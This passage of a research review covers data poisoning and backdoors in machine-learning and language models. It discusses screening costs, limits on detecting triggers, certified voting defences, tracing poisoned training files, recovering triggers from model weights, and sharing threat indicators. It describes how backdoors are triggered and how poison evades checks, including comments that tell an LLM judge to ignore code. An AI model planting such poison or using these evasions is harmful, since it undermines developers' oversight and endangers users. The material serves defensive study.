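Checking outputs largely avoids the rarity problem. A handful of false articles may be impossible to find in a web crawl, but if they affect the model, false claims will make up a much larger share of its answers on that subject than the articles did of the crawl. The check also works when the developer has no access to the training data. But it has to run for as long as the model is in use, and it can only assess the kinds of claims that the graph covers. It may flag a true discovery that the graph doesn't yet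 include, and it would not detect a backdoor that makes a model run a command.

### What screening costs

Gradient-based screening is fast enough to be practical for fine-tuning data. GradSentry took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or less than four minutes for each of its datasets. Reddy and colleagues processed their 939,343 examples in 61 minutes on eight H100 chips. They reduced the computation by using a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and calculating gradients for just its last four blocks of layers.

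Screening the 9.7 billion web pages in the Olmo collection at the same speed would take about 84,000 chip-hours. Training the largest original Olmo 3 model took about 1.4 million, so screening would add roughly 6%. The estimate is rough because web pages may be longer than fine-tuning examples, but it suggests that the computation required doesn't by itself rule out gradient screening for pretraining.

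Screening with a language-model judge could take more computation. In training, calculating the gradient and updating the weights takes about twice as much computation as reading the text, so reading accounts for about a third of the total. A judge as large as the model being trained would therefore add about a third to the computation for pretraining if it read the same text once. A judge one tenth the size would add about 3%, but it would probably be less accurate.

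Other methods scale badly. GraCeFul may need to compare every pair of examples, or about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 examples and 5,000 trillion for 100 million. The method of Thota and Nilizadeh requires a model that has already trained on the suspect data. This adds little computation in fine-tuning, where estimating influence for a 400-million-parameter model took less than an hour on one chip. In pretraining, it would mean training the model once to find the poison and again without it. A developer could use a small model for the first run, but a small model may not learn the backdoor. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the smallest model hardly responded to a rare trigger even with 50,000 poisoned documents.

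Developers can save money by running a fast filter on everything and a slower one only on what the fast filter flags. But any poison that the fast filter misses never reaches the slower one. If the StarCoder2 filters had come first, only 6.4% of the Poison Fountain code would have reached a more careful check.

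## Can any defence guarantee that poison is caught or harmless?

No screen can be guaranteed to find poison without some assumption about the attack or some extra information about the data. A defence can guarantee that any poison left in the data does only limited harm, but the strongest known guarantee of this kind holds only for a small number of poisoned examples, and providing it usually makes the model less accurate.

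### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary pattern

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors in general, because a trigger may be no different from a natural feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels were still correct, and a cat in a hat is unusual but plausible. Models trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else.

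An attacker may not have to change the data. Models trained on the original ImageNet can mistake other objects for a tennis ball if someone adds a small tennis ball to the picture. Earlier researchers found that antlers similarly make CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

Suppose two developers have identical datasets with many pictures of cats in hats. An attacker added the hats to one developer's pictures, while the other developer's pictures show cats whose owners dressed them up. A screen that examines only the data must return the same result for both datasets, so it will be wrong about one of them. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the datasets differ only in how the pictures came about, which a good provenance record might reveal.

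Every screen must therefore rely on some assumption, as the clustering and spectral tests do, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) identifies conditions under which no spectral method can detect a backdoor, and warns that attackers could use poisoned examples that are almost identical to clean ones in the model's representations.

A model that a hat can fool has a weakness no matter who put the hats there. But a screen can't remove every pattern that strongly affects the model's answers, because some of those patterns are good evidence, as antlers are for identifying a deer.

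### The assumption that restores detection

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is anything that an example either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the recorded label on examples with the feature, when k of the training examples have it. The feature's strength is the improvement from adding one more:

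s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

An effective backdoor has to be strong in this sense. To work, it must make the model give the attacker's answer when all the poisoned examples are present but not when there are none, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. The researchers assume that the trigger is stronger by some margin than any other feature that occurs in the same number of examples. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a screen based on strength would not single out the attacker's.

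They also assume that adding up a fixed contribution from each training example can predict the model's output. Under these two assumptions, they prove that the poisoned examples are the only solution to a certain optimisation problem. But solving it takes several days even with commercial software, and the developer has to know how many examples are poisoned. The researchers therefore used a faster, approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover.

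This worked well on CIFAR-10. Before screening, models correctly classified 11% to 76% of images with the trigger, depending on the attack. After the researchers removed the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the training images, that share rose to 83% to 85% for all eight attacks. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Against one attack with 1.5% poison, accuracy on images with the trigger was 20% with SPECTRE and 85% with the new method.

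The assumption failed at first in one experiment, where 5% of the images were poisoned. With so many poisoned images, adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers solved this by using smaller random samples of the data, but they could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. The method also requires too much computation to use on large language models, since each experiment required training 100,000 small models.

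### Other ways to make detection possible

A guarantee can rest on a clean earlier version of the data instead of an assumption about the trigger. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove that if a data source was once clean, a reasonably fast test can tell with better than chance accuracy whether someone has since poisoned it. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. "Better than chance" is a weak guarantee, but on two image datasets the test's error rates were within 1.2 percentage points of those of the best existing methods. Like hash checks, the test doesn't help with a raw web crawl, which has no clean earlier version.

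Kaneko (2026) asks in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that nobody else can reconstruct. If triggers worked like digital signatures, the attacker could always make more, so blocking known ones would be useless.

Kaneko proves that a backdoor cannot both work and resist reconstruction by a defender when the attacker's rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by the same method. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor did both.

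This result doesn't help a developer discover a backdoor. The developer needs examples of inputs that activate it, which might come from safety testing, investigating an incident or another organisation that has seen the attack. The proof also doesn't apply to backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences in 2026, and none reliably stopped their poison. They recommend combining provenance checks with audits of the dataset as a whole and of the trained model, although their own model audits worked less well on backdoors.

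### A limit on the average damage

The second guarantee doesn't require the developer to find all the poison. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated roughly how much damage any attack could do to a simple classifier if the developer removes outliers before training. They assumed that the attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and can add any examples that the filter lets through.

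Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. Its total loss therefore can't be higher than that of any other model, so the developer can pick one for comparison. Each poisoned example adds at most the highest loss that the comparison model has on anything that passes the filter. This gives an approximate upper limit:

loss after the attack ≤ A + εB

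The limit is A + εB, where A is the comparison model's average loss on the clean data, B is its highest loss on any example that passes the filter, and ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. If A is 0.02, B is 1.5 and ε is 3%, the limit is 0.02 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.065. A stricter filter reduces B and therefore the possible damage. The researchers search for the comparison model that gives the lowest limit. The same search produces a strong attack, which lets them check whether the limit is realistic.

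"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first tests an ideal filter that knows the true average of each class. Even after adding 30% poison, this filter guaranteed an error rate of no more than 7% on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and no more than 10% on images of dogs and fish. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, because the reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant, and the attacker could combine these in ways that passed the filter.

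A real filter must estimate the averages from data that may be poisoned. With 5% poison or less, the image datasets were still safe. With 30%, the poison shifted the averages enough that the filter let more harmful examples through, and the error rate on the handwritten digits reached 40%.

The limit holds only under several conditions:

- The loss must be convex, which roughly means that training has no false lowest points to get stuck in. This excludes neural networks.
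- The dataset must be large enough for the loss in training to be close to the loss on new data.
- The clean examples that the filter removes must not matter much to the model.
- The developer must do the calculation on clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore intend it for comparing defences at the design stage, and don't claim to certify models in use.

The limit also applies only to average loss, which a backdoor barely changes.

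### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee for individual answers that works with neural networks. The developer splits the training data into k parts and trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on every input, and the answer with the most votes becomes the output.

A hash function decides which part each example goes into, based only on the example itself. It doesn't need to be as secure as SHA-256. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. Adding a poisoned example therefore can't move any other example to a different part, so each inserted example affects only one model. Training must also be repeatable, so that a model whose part hasn't changed always votes the same way.

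Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture, with 600 for "cat", 300 for "dog" and the other 100 spread over other answers. In the worst case, each poisoned example switches one vote from "cat" to "dog". After 149 insertions, "cat" still wins by 451 to 449. After 150, each has 450. Levine and Feizi settle ties by the order of the classes, so the 150th insertion changes the answer only if "dog" comes first. In general, the number of insertions or removals that the vote is certain to tolerate is

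r = ⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋

where a and b are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the example from one part and may add the new version to another. The vote in this example is therefore certain to withstand 74 altered examples. Even if all k models agree, r can't be more than half of k.

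The guarantee doesn't require clean training data or knowledge of the attack. If at most 149 of the examples are poisoned, the answer is the same as it would have been without them, although it could still be wrong. Many poisoned examples in the same part can change only that part's one vote.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method also works against backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. But the developer has to calculate the margin for the input with the trigger, because a large margin for the same input without the trigger doesn't guarantee anything once the trigger is added.

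### What the vote costs

Each model trains on only a small part of the data, so more models means a higher possible guarantee but weaker individual models. Levine and Feizi tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German road signs (GTSRB). In the table below, "changes tolerated" is the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images still have an answer that is both correct and guaranteed. The training times assume that one graphics chip trains the models one after another:

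| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated | Total training time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |
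| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

The results for CIFAR-10 are poor. The best setting tolerated nine changes in a training set of 50,000, and its accuracy was 70%, whereas the models in Tran and colleagues' tests reached 92% to 93%. With 1,000 parts, each model trained on only about 50 images. Training times are modest, but every input has to go through all the models, so running k models takes about k times as much computation as running one of the same size.

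The vote does much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share representations learned from the whole set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

Accuracy falls because voting makes the system ignore patterns that only a few examples contain. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that some of these patterns are important for good performance. If only ten training images show a rare breed of dog, at most ten of 1,000 models will have trained on one.

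*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat better guarantees by splitting the data more finely and using each piece in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task requires at least n clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones in a training set of N. If this unproved claim is correct, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

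Real attacks may do far less damage than the guarantee allows for, because the guarantee assumes that one poisoned example can completely control a model's vote. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) compares the guarantee with a real attack on MNIST. With 1% poison, or 600 examples, a vote of 1,200 models guaranteed none of the answers, because 600 examples could control half the models. Yet the best known attack on overall accuracy, using 3% poison, lowered a single undefended network's accuracy only from over 99% to about 90%.

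Other methods do not need many models. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect training, usually by adding random noise, but Esfandiari and colleagues note that it makes models perform worse. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) calculates exact guarantees for ordinary training. It describes the guarantees from differential privacy as statistical and available only in limited settings.

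### Guarantees for language models

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) described guaranteed defences against backdoors in language models as still lacking. Voting is harder to apply to text than to labels. A language model chooses each token partly based on the ones before it, so changing one token can change everything that follows. The same answer can also be worded in many acceptable ways, which can split the vote.

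Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted the method by having the models vote on each token or short phrase. They distinguish between guaranteeing that an answer won't change at all and that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer. The second is often easier to guarantee. In the earlier vote of 600 to 300, 150 insertions could change the winner. But a harmful answer with no votes would need 300 insertions just to tie with the other two, each moving one vote from the winner.

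In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each, and had the copies vote on which tool to call. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a wrong tool of the attacker's choice. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics chip, while a single model took 0.3 seconds. Running all the models at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

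Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Guarantees for longer text were much weaker. The researchers split a dataset of preferred and rejected answers into 20 parts and used it to fine-tune models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Their best voting method could guarantee an average of about eight tokens against one changed example, but only about one token against nine changed examples. They could rule out a particular harmful answer for longer, averaging 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight or nine tokens against nine changes.

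Voting also worked better in practice than the guarantees suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, an attack that succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model succeeded 5.7% of the time against the vote. This was the vote's worst result in 24 comparisons. Even so, they list backdoors with triggers among the problems their guarantees leave unsolved.

These guarantees cover only fine-tuning data. All 500 models in the tool test started from the same pretrained model, so they would all inherit a backdoor planted in pretraining and could all vote for the attacker's answer. To protect against that, a developer would also have to split the pretraining data. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents would require at least 500 models, even if the models otherwise always agreed. This would probably stop the attack in the 250-document study, since each model would train on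 only half a poisoned document on average. But each model would also train on only about 12 billion tokens of the Olmo mix, no more than the smallest model in that study did.

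## How are poisoned examples traced after a model misbehaves?

An investigation can start from a single bad output, for instance when a programmer reports that a coding assistant suggested insecure code. This gives the investigator something that a screen before training lacks, which is an example of what the poison does. How far the investigation can get depends on what other evidence is available:

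| Evidence available | Best likely result |
|---|---|
| The bad output, the model, its training data and a provenance record | The supplier or website that the poison came from |
| The same evidence without a provenance record | A set of suspect training examples |
| The model, and a guess about what it does wrong | A phrase that sets off the behaviour |
| The model, and the version from before fine-tuning | The kind of task on which it misbehaves, and perhaps the planted words |

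Other organisations could search their own data or test their own models for any of these. However, an investigation may end with only a suspicion that something is wrong with the model.

### Narrowing down the training data

Traceback means working back from a bad output to the training examples that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first traceback method for neural networks. The investigator needs the exact input that the model got wrong, the wrong answer, the model and all its training data.

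Estimating each training example's influence on the wrong answer works poorly for finding poisoned examples, because the attack depends on many of them acting together and a single one has little effect. In tests on CIFAR-10, this method's precision and recall were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

They therefore search for groups of examples:

1. For each training example, estimate how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example.
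2. Use k-means to split the examples into two groups with different effects on the weights.
3. For each group, train a copy of the model to forget it. The copy should give every label the same probability on that group, but still answer correctly on the rest of the training data.
4. Give the copy the input from the incident. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, the forgotten group is innocent, so set it aside.
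5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining examples until there is no innocent group left to remove.

In symbols, a group is innocent if

ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y)

where x is the input from the incident, y is the wrong answer, F is the original model, F⁻ is the copy that has forgotten the group, and ℓ is the loss, which is low when the model is confident in y. In one CIFAR-10 test, the average loss was 0.09 for the original model, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong answer. It fell to 0.02 (98%) when the model forgot an innocent group and rose to 6.91 (0.1%) when it forgot a poisoned one. Forgetting clean data strengthens the attack because poison then makes up more of what the model remembers.

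The method worked well on nine combinations of attack and dataset. These are five of them, with running times on one graphics chip:

| Attack | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yellow square as trigger, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Yellow square as trigger, ImageNet | 1.28 million | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Real glasses as trigger, faces | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
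| Clean-label poison without a trigger, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Clean-label backdoor, malware detector | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The spectral test, run on the same data after the incident, was almost as good on the yellow squares, but its precision was only 43.2% on the glasses and 2.1% on the malware detector.

The poisoned examples that traceback missed were mostly harmless. Removing the missed photographs of people in glasses lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of random poisoned photographs. Attempts to hide the poison mainly weakened the attack. In a face recognition test, adding 10,000 images designed to confuse the grouping cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%, while traceback's precision was still 94.1%.

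Models also make mistakes for reasons other than poisoning. If neither group passes the test in the first round, the method rules out poison as the cause. It did so correctly in all 2,500 trials that used ordinary mistakes or inputs altered to fool a clean model.

All of these tests involved classifiers, and the attacks with false labels poisoned 10% of the training data. The results provide little evidence about finding 250 poisoned documents in a web crawl.

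### From examples to a source

A developer can trace suspect examples to their source only if it recorded where each one came from. If most of them came from one labelling contractor, the developer can stop using that contractor and warn others. If they came from many contractors but passed through one server, an intruder may have changed them there.

Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could design an incident so that traceback implicates an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person check the result before anyone acts on it, and that developers keep provenance records that nobody can alter undetected.

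Tracing is more direct in federated learning because each participant sends its own updates to the shared model. *UTrace* (2024) and *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) therefore look for malicious participants instead of individual examples. The second method requires the server to save the shared model and the participants' updates at intervals during training. The same paper also reports that the method of Shan and colleagues does less well on ordinary training data when the data is unbalanced.

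### Tracing insecure code

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) presented CodeTracer, a traceback method for models that complete programmers' code. It relies on resemblance between the bad output and the poisoned files the model learned from, not on estimates of influence.

First, a language model reads the programmer's prompt and the insecure completion and describes the flaw, including other ways to write it. CodeTracer then splits every training file into functions and compares each function's representation with that of the insecure code. It keeps the 500 files with the closest matches. Finally, the language model checks each of these files for the same flaw.

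CodeTracer was tested on code models fine-tuned on 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one attack that needs seven versions of each file. The tests covered eight attacks with three kinds of security flaw. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and it took 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per incident. It also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files each time, so in the cases with 20 poisoned files, only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned. The result is still useful in those cases, because fewer than 100 files were flagged and a person can read that many.

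Some clean files may contain the same flaw because a programmer made an honest mistake. CodeTracer can't tell these from an attacker's files because it looks only for the flaw, not for who put it there or why.

The ten methods that Gao and colleagues used for comparison did much worse, but only *Poison Forensics* was designed to trace training data. Three were designed to find which AI agent caused a group's failure, and six to find which documents supplied with a question shaped the answer. *Poison Forensics* missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files and flagged 68 to 330 clean ones. Gao and colleagues think it failed because the poisoned code looks too much like ordinary code to form a separate group.

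CodeTracer also worked with eight million clean files, missing at most 2% of the poisoned ones. Padding the insecure functions with irrelevant code to evade it raised the share it missed to only 5%, and adding comments that told the language model to ignore those functions raised it to only 2%.

Searching the training data for text that resembles the bad output would probably fail when the poison looks different. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a model trained on lists of numbers learned to answer in German, so a search for German text would have found nothing.

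### Recovering a trigger from the model alone

An investigator who downloads a model from a public site usually has no training data to search. They may still be able to recover a trigger, but not by trying every phrase, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² possible triggers of five tokens.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) narrow the search by using the fact that models tend to memorise poisoned examples. They give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens. They then add each string that recurs in the results to ordinary prompts. A string is suspect if it makes the model's output less varied and very different from usual, and if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

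The scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, one token from a five-token trigger alone set off the backdoor about half the time. According to the trade site AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and found working triggers for most of the models that had learned to write insecure code.

Later tests by others were less favourable. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption about memorisation on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The scanner is better suited to detecting fixed phrases than triggers that depend on the subject or tone of a conversation.

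An investigator may recover a phrase that triggers the harmful behaviour but isn't the one the attacker planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful answers. Recovering one of these words proves that the model has a problem, but searching the training data for it may find nothing.

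### The ToxScreen benchmark

In *ToxScreen* (July 2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested trigger recovery on a much larger scale. They made about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, write in a very negative tone or criticise one particular person. The investigator had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean version of the model.

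The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried every entry on about 150 prompts. The planted trigger caused the behaviour most often in 14 of 28 settings and was among the top three in 17. An investigator can therefore often recognise the trigger among many candidates, but a real investigator would first have to include it in the list. That is feasible if the trigger is a single token, because the investigator can try the whole vocabulary, but not if it is an arbitrary phrase.

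Three methods that use gradients to build a trigger step by step never found the planted trigger. They instead produced general jailbreaks, which work on many models, poisoned or not.

False triggers were common in some models. In a backdoored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random candidates changed the label to "safe", so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only 345th.

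Hughes and colleagues removed most of the false triggers with a second measurement. They calculated how strongly small changes to the input and the weights together affect the model's internal signal for refusing a request. Planted triggers weakened this effect much more than most jailbreaks did. Nearly all the planted triggers passed this filter, but as before, they had been on the candidate list from the start.

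When the trigger is an idea, the investigator may recover only the general subject. A model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%.

A shift in benchmark scores can suggest that a model has a backdoor without revealing the trigger. Backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10% from those of clean models with otherwise identical training. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning. But the investigator they describe has no clean model for comparison, and harmless fine-tuning could also change the score, so a shift is only grounds for suspicion.

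### Finding the poisoned task

Some attacks have no trigger phrase because the behaviour appears whenever the model does a certain kind of task. For example, a poisoned model might mention Guatemala in most of the poems it writes. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) describes a method for finding both the task and the planted words. The method compares a fine-tuned model's outputs with those of the base model and requires neither model's weights.

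The method first gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. If the two sets of probabilities are p and q and their average is m, the difference between them is

D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. D is zero when the models agree exactly. The method averages D over all the prompts for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

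Clean fine-tuning also changes a model, so a large difference isn't proof of poison. The second step collects 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks. The method reports poison if a word or short phrase that the base model never uses appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed had not worked well. Of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses, it identified the correct task for 45. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model had picked up the habit of writing "make sure" when it summarised conversations.

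The shortlist of three tasks is important for avoiding false alarms. When the researchers ran the second step on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. But the list of tasks has to include the right one. Without it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. It also tends to miss planted words that the base model already uses, such as "birds" in poems.

In the same study, the Microsoft scanner flagged none of the 18 models with poisoned tasks. It flagged two of four models that did have trigger phrases, and correctly identified the phrase in both. An investigator who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect would need to use both methods, and a clean result from either is weak evidence that a model is safe.

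### Testing a suspicion by retraining

To test a set of suspect examples, the developer can remove them, retrain the model in the same way and see whether the behaviour disappears. Since results vary between training runs, the developer should ideally repeat this several times and compare these models with others trained after removing the same number of random examples.

Gao and colleagues applied the basic test to their code models. Before any files were removed, the attacks succeeded 17% to 89% of the time. Removing the files that CodeTracer had flagged cut the success rate to at most 3%, while removing those that *Poison Forensics* had flagged left it between 7% and 84%.

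If the behaviour disappears, the attack depended on poisoned examples in the suspect set, but other examples in the set may have been clean. In the cases with 20 poisoned files, most of the files that CodeTracer flagged were clean. If the behaviour remains, the suspects may still be poisoned, because the developer may have missed enough other poisoned examples to keep the attack working, as happened in one of the TraceGuard tests.

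Retraining is affordable when the poison is in a small fine-tuning set, because the developer can start again from the pretrained model. It is far more expensive when the poison is in the pretraining data. For the largest original Olmo 3 model, it would cost about $16.5 million to retrain three times with the suspected examples removed and three times with random examples removed.

Developers save copies of a model during training, but restarting from one of them may not help much. If 250 poisoned documents are at random positions in the data, the first will appear on average after 0.4% of the training, or about five hours into a 56-day run, so developers would have to repeat almost all the work.

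Making the existing model forget the suspect examples, as Shan and colleagues do, takes much less compute than retraining but only approximates its result. The developer could also train a clean model on the suspect examples, mixed with ordinary examples of the same task, to see if the behaviour appears.

An investigator without the training data can't run any of these tests. Running the model with and without a suspected trigger can still confirm that the trigger works, but it can't show whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or from tampering with the weights.

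## What can one organisation usefully tell another about a poisoning attack?

An organisation that investigates a poisoned model may find several kinds of evidence worth sharing, such as a trigger phrase or a description of what the attacker did. The best indicators are hard for the attacker to change and rare in harmless data.

### Assets and indicators

Ordinary threat intelligence is mostly about networks, servers and software. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews how threat intelligence would have to change for AI. It adds training datasets, model weights, model designs and the systems that run finished models to the assets that defenders need information about.

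*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) groups datasets and models with older assets like passwords and encryption keys. Someone who steals a password may use it to alter a dataset, so a report of poisoning can include ordinary indicators, such as the network address from which an intruder logged in.

Most of the concrete indicators in the review are of this ordinary kind. One set comes from malicious model files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It consists of four file hashes, two repository names and one network address. The files contained hidden programs, so they are malware, not poisoned training data. Another set consists of four network addresses from an analysis of malicious models. Two of these have no attack dates and belong to research or education networks, so they may be traces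 of research.

Indicators specific to AI are mostly still proposals. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest unusual patterns in datasets, suspicious weights and altered training scripts, but leave defining and testing these to future research. A developer can't search for an "unusual pattern" until somebody specifies it. MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue that links attacks to the files and other digital objects they involve, lists no such objects yet on its *Poison Training Data* page.

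### How good are the public databases?

Krawczyk and colleagues consider the AI Incident Database and MITRE's ATLAS the most mature and reliable sources. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and in March 2026 it had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents. Nearly every entry has the basic facts, such as the date, the system and the people harmed, but contributors often leave out the optional classifications, which can include the cause of the failure. The basic fields have no place for a hash or a trigger phrase. A developer can learn from an entry that something went wrong, but usually not what to search for.

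The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is much smaller. The review counted 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports, two of them from 2025. Its classification includes data poisoning but also covers faults that nobody planted. One of the 2025 reports is about a model that judged a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country the sentence named.

These databases are also a poor guide to how common poisoning is. Of the 93 threats to machine learning that Foundjem and colleagues collected, 55 came from research papers and only 38 from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database together.

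### Which indicators are easy to change?

An attacker can change some indicators in seconds, while others take much more work:

| Indicator | What the attacker has to do to change it |
|---|---|
| File hash | Change one character |
| Exact text | Reword the passage |
| Trigger phrase | Choose a new phrase and publish new poison that contains it |
| Domain or account | Get a new one, publish the poison again and wait for developers to collect it |
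| Method | Find a different way to get poison into the data or to make it work |

The order is approximate. A new domain may cost a few dollars, but an account with a long history of good contributions could take years to replace.

In network security, attackers can abandon an indicator once they learn that defenders know about it. Poisoners have less freedom because copies of their work remain in datasets they don't control. Choosing a new trigger doesn't change the pages a crawler saved last year, and anyone who wants to use a backdoor in an existing model still needs a trigger that works on it. Even a file hash can therefore help developers clean up old data.

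A rare phrase produces few false alarms as an indicator, but a domain may produce many if the attacker posted comments on popular sites, where most pages are harmless. Graf and colleagues studied this scenario. Domains can also change owners, so a warning about one should include dates. A description of the attack method doesn't identify any files, so the recipient has to design its own search.

### Exact and similarity hashes

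Any edit to a file, even an added space, changes its SHA-256 hash, so an exact comparison fails if an attacker or a program that tidies up web pages has altered the file.

Developers can recognise edited copies by comparing short sequences of words instead. For example, a poisoned document of 104 words contains 100 overlapping five-word sequences (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on). If all 100 are different, changing one letter in the middle of the document affects only the five sequences that include the changed word and leaves the other 95 the same.

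A common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of sequences that two documents share by the number of distinct sequences in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

After the one-letter edit, the documents share 95 of 105 distinct sequences, so their similarity is about 0.90. If someone then changes a second word far from the first, the documents share 90 sequences and each has ten that the other lacks, so their similarity falls to 90/110, or about 0.82. A developer who searches for documents with a similarity above 0.8 would find both edited copies, while a search by SHA-256 hash would find neither.

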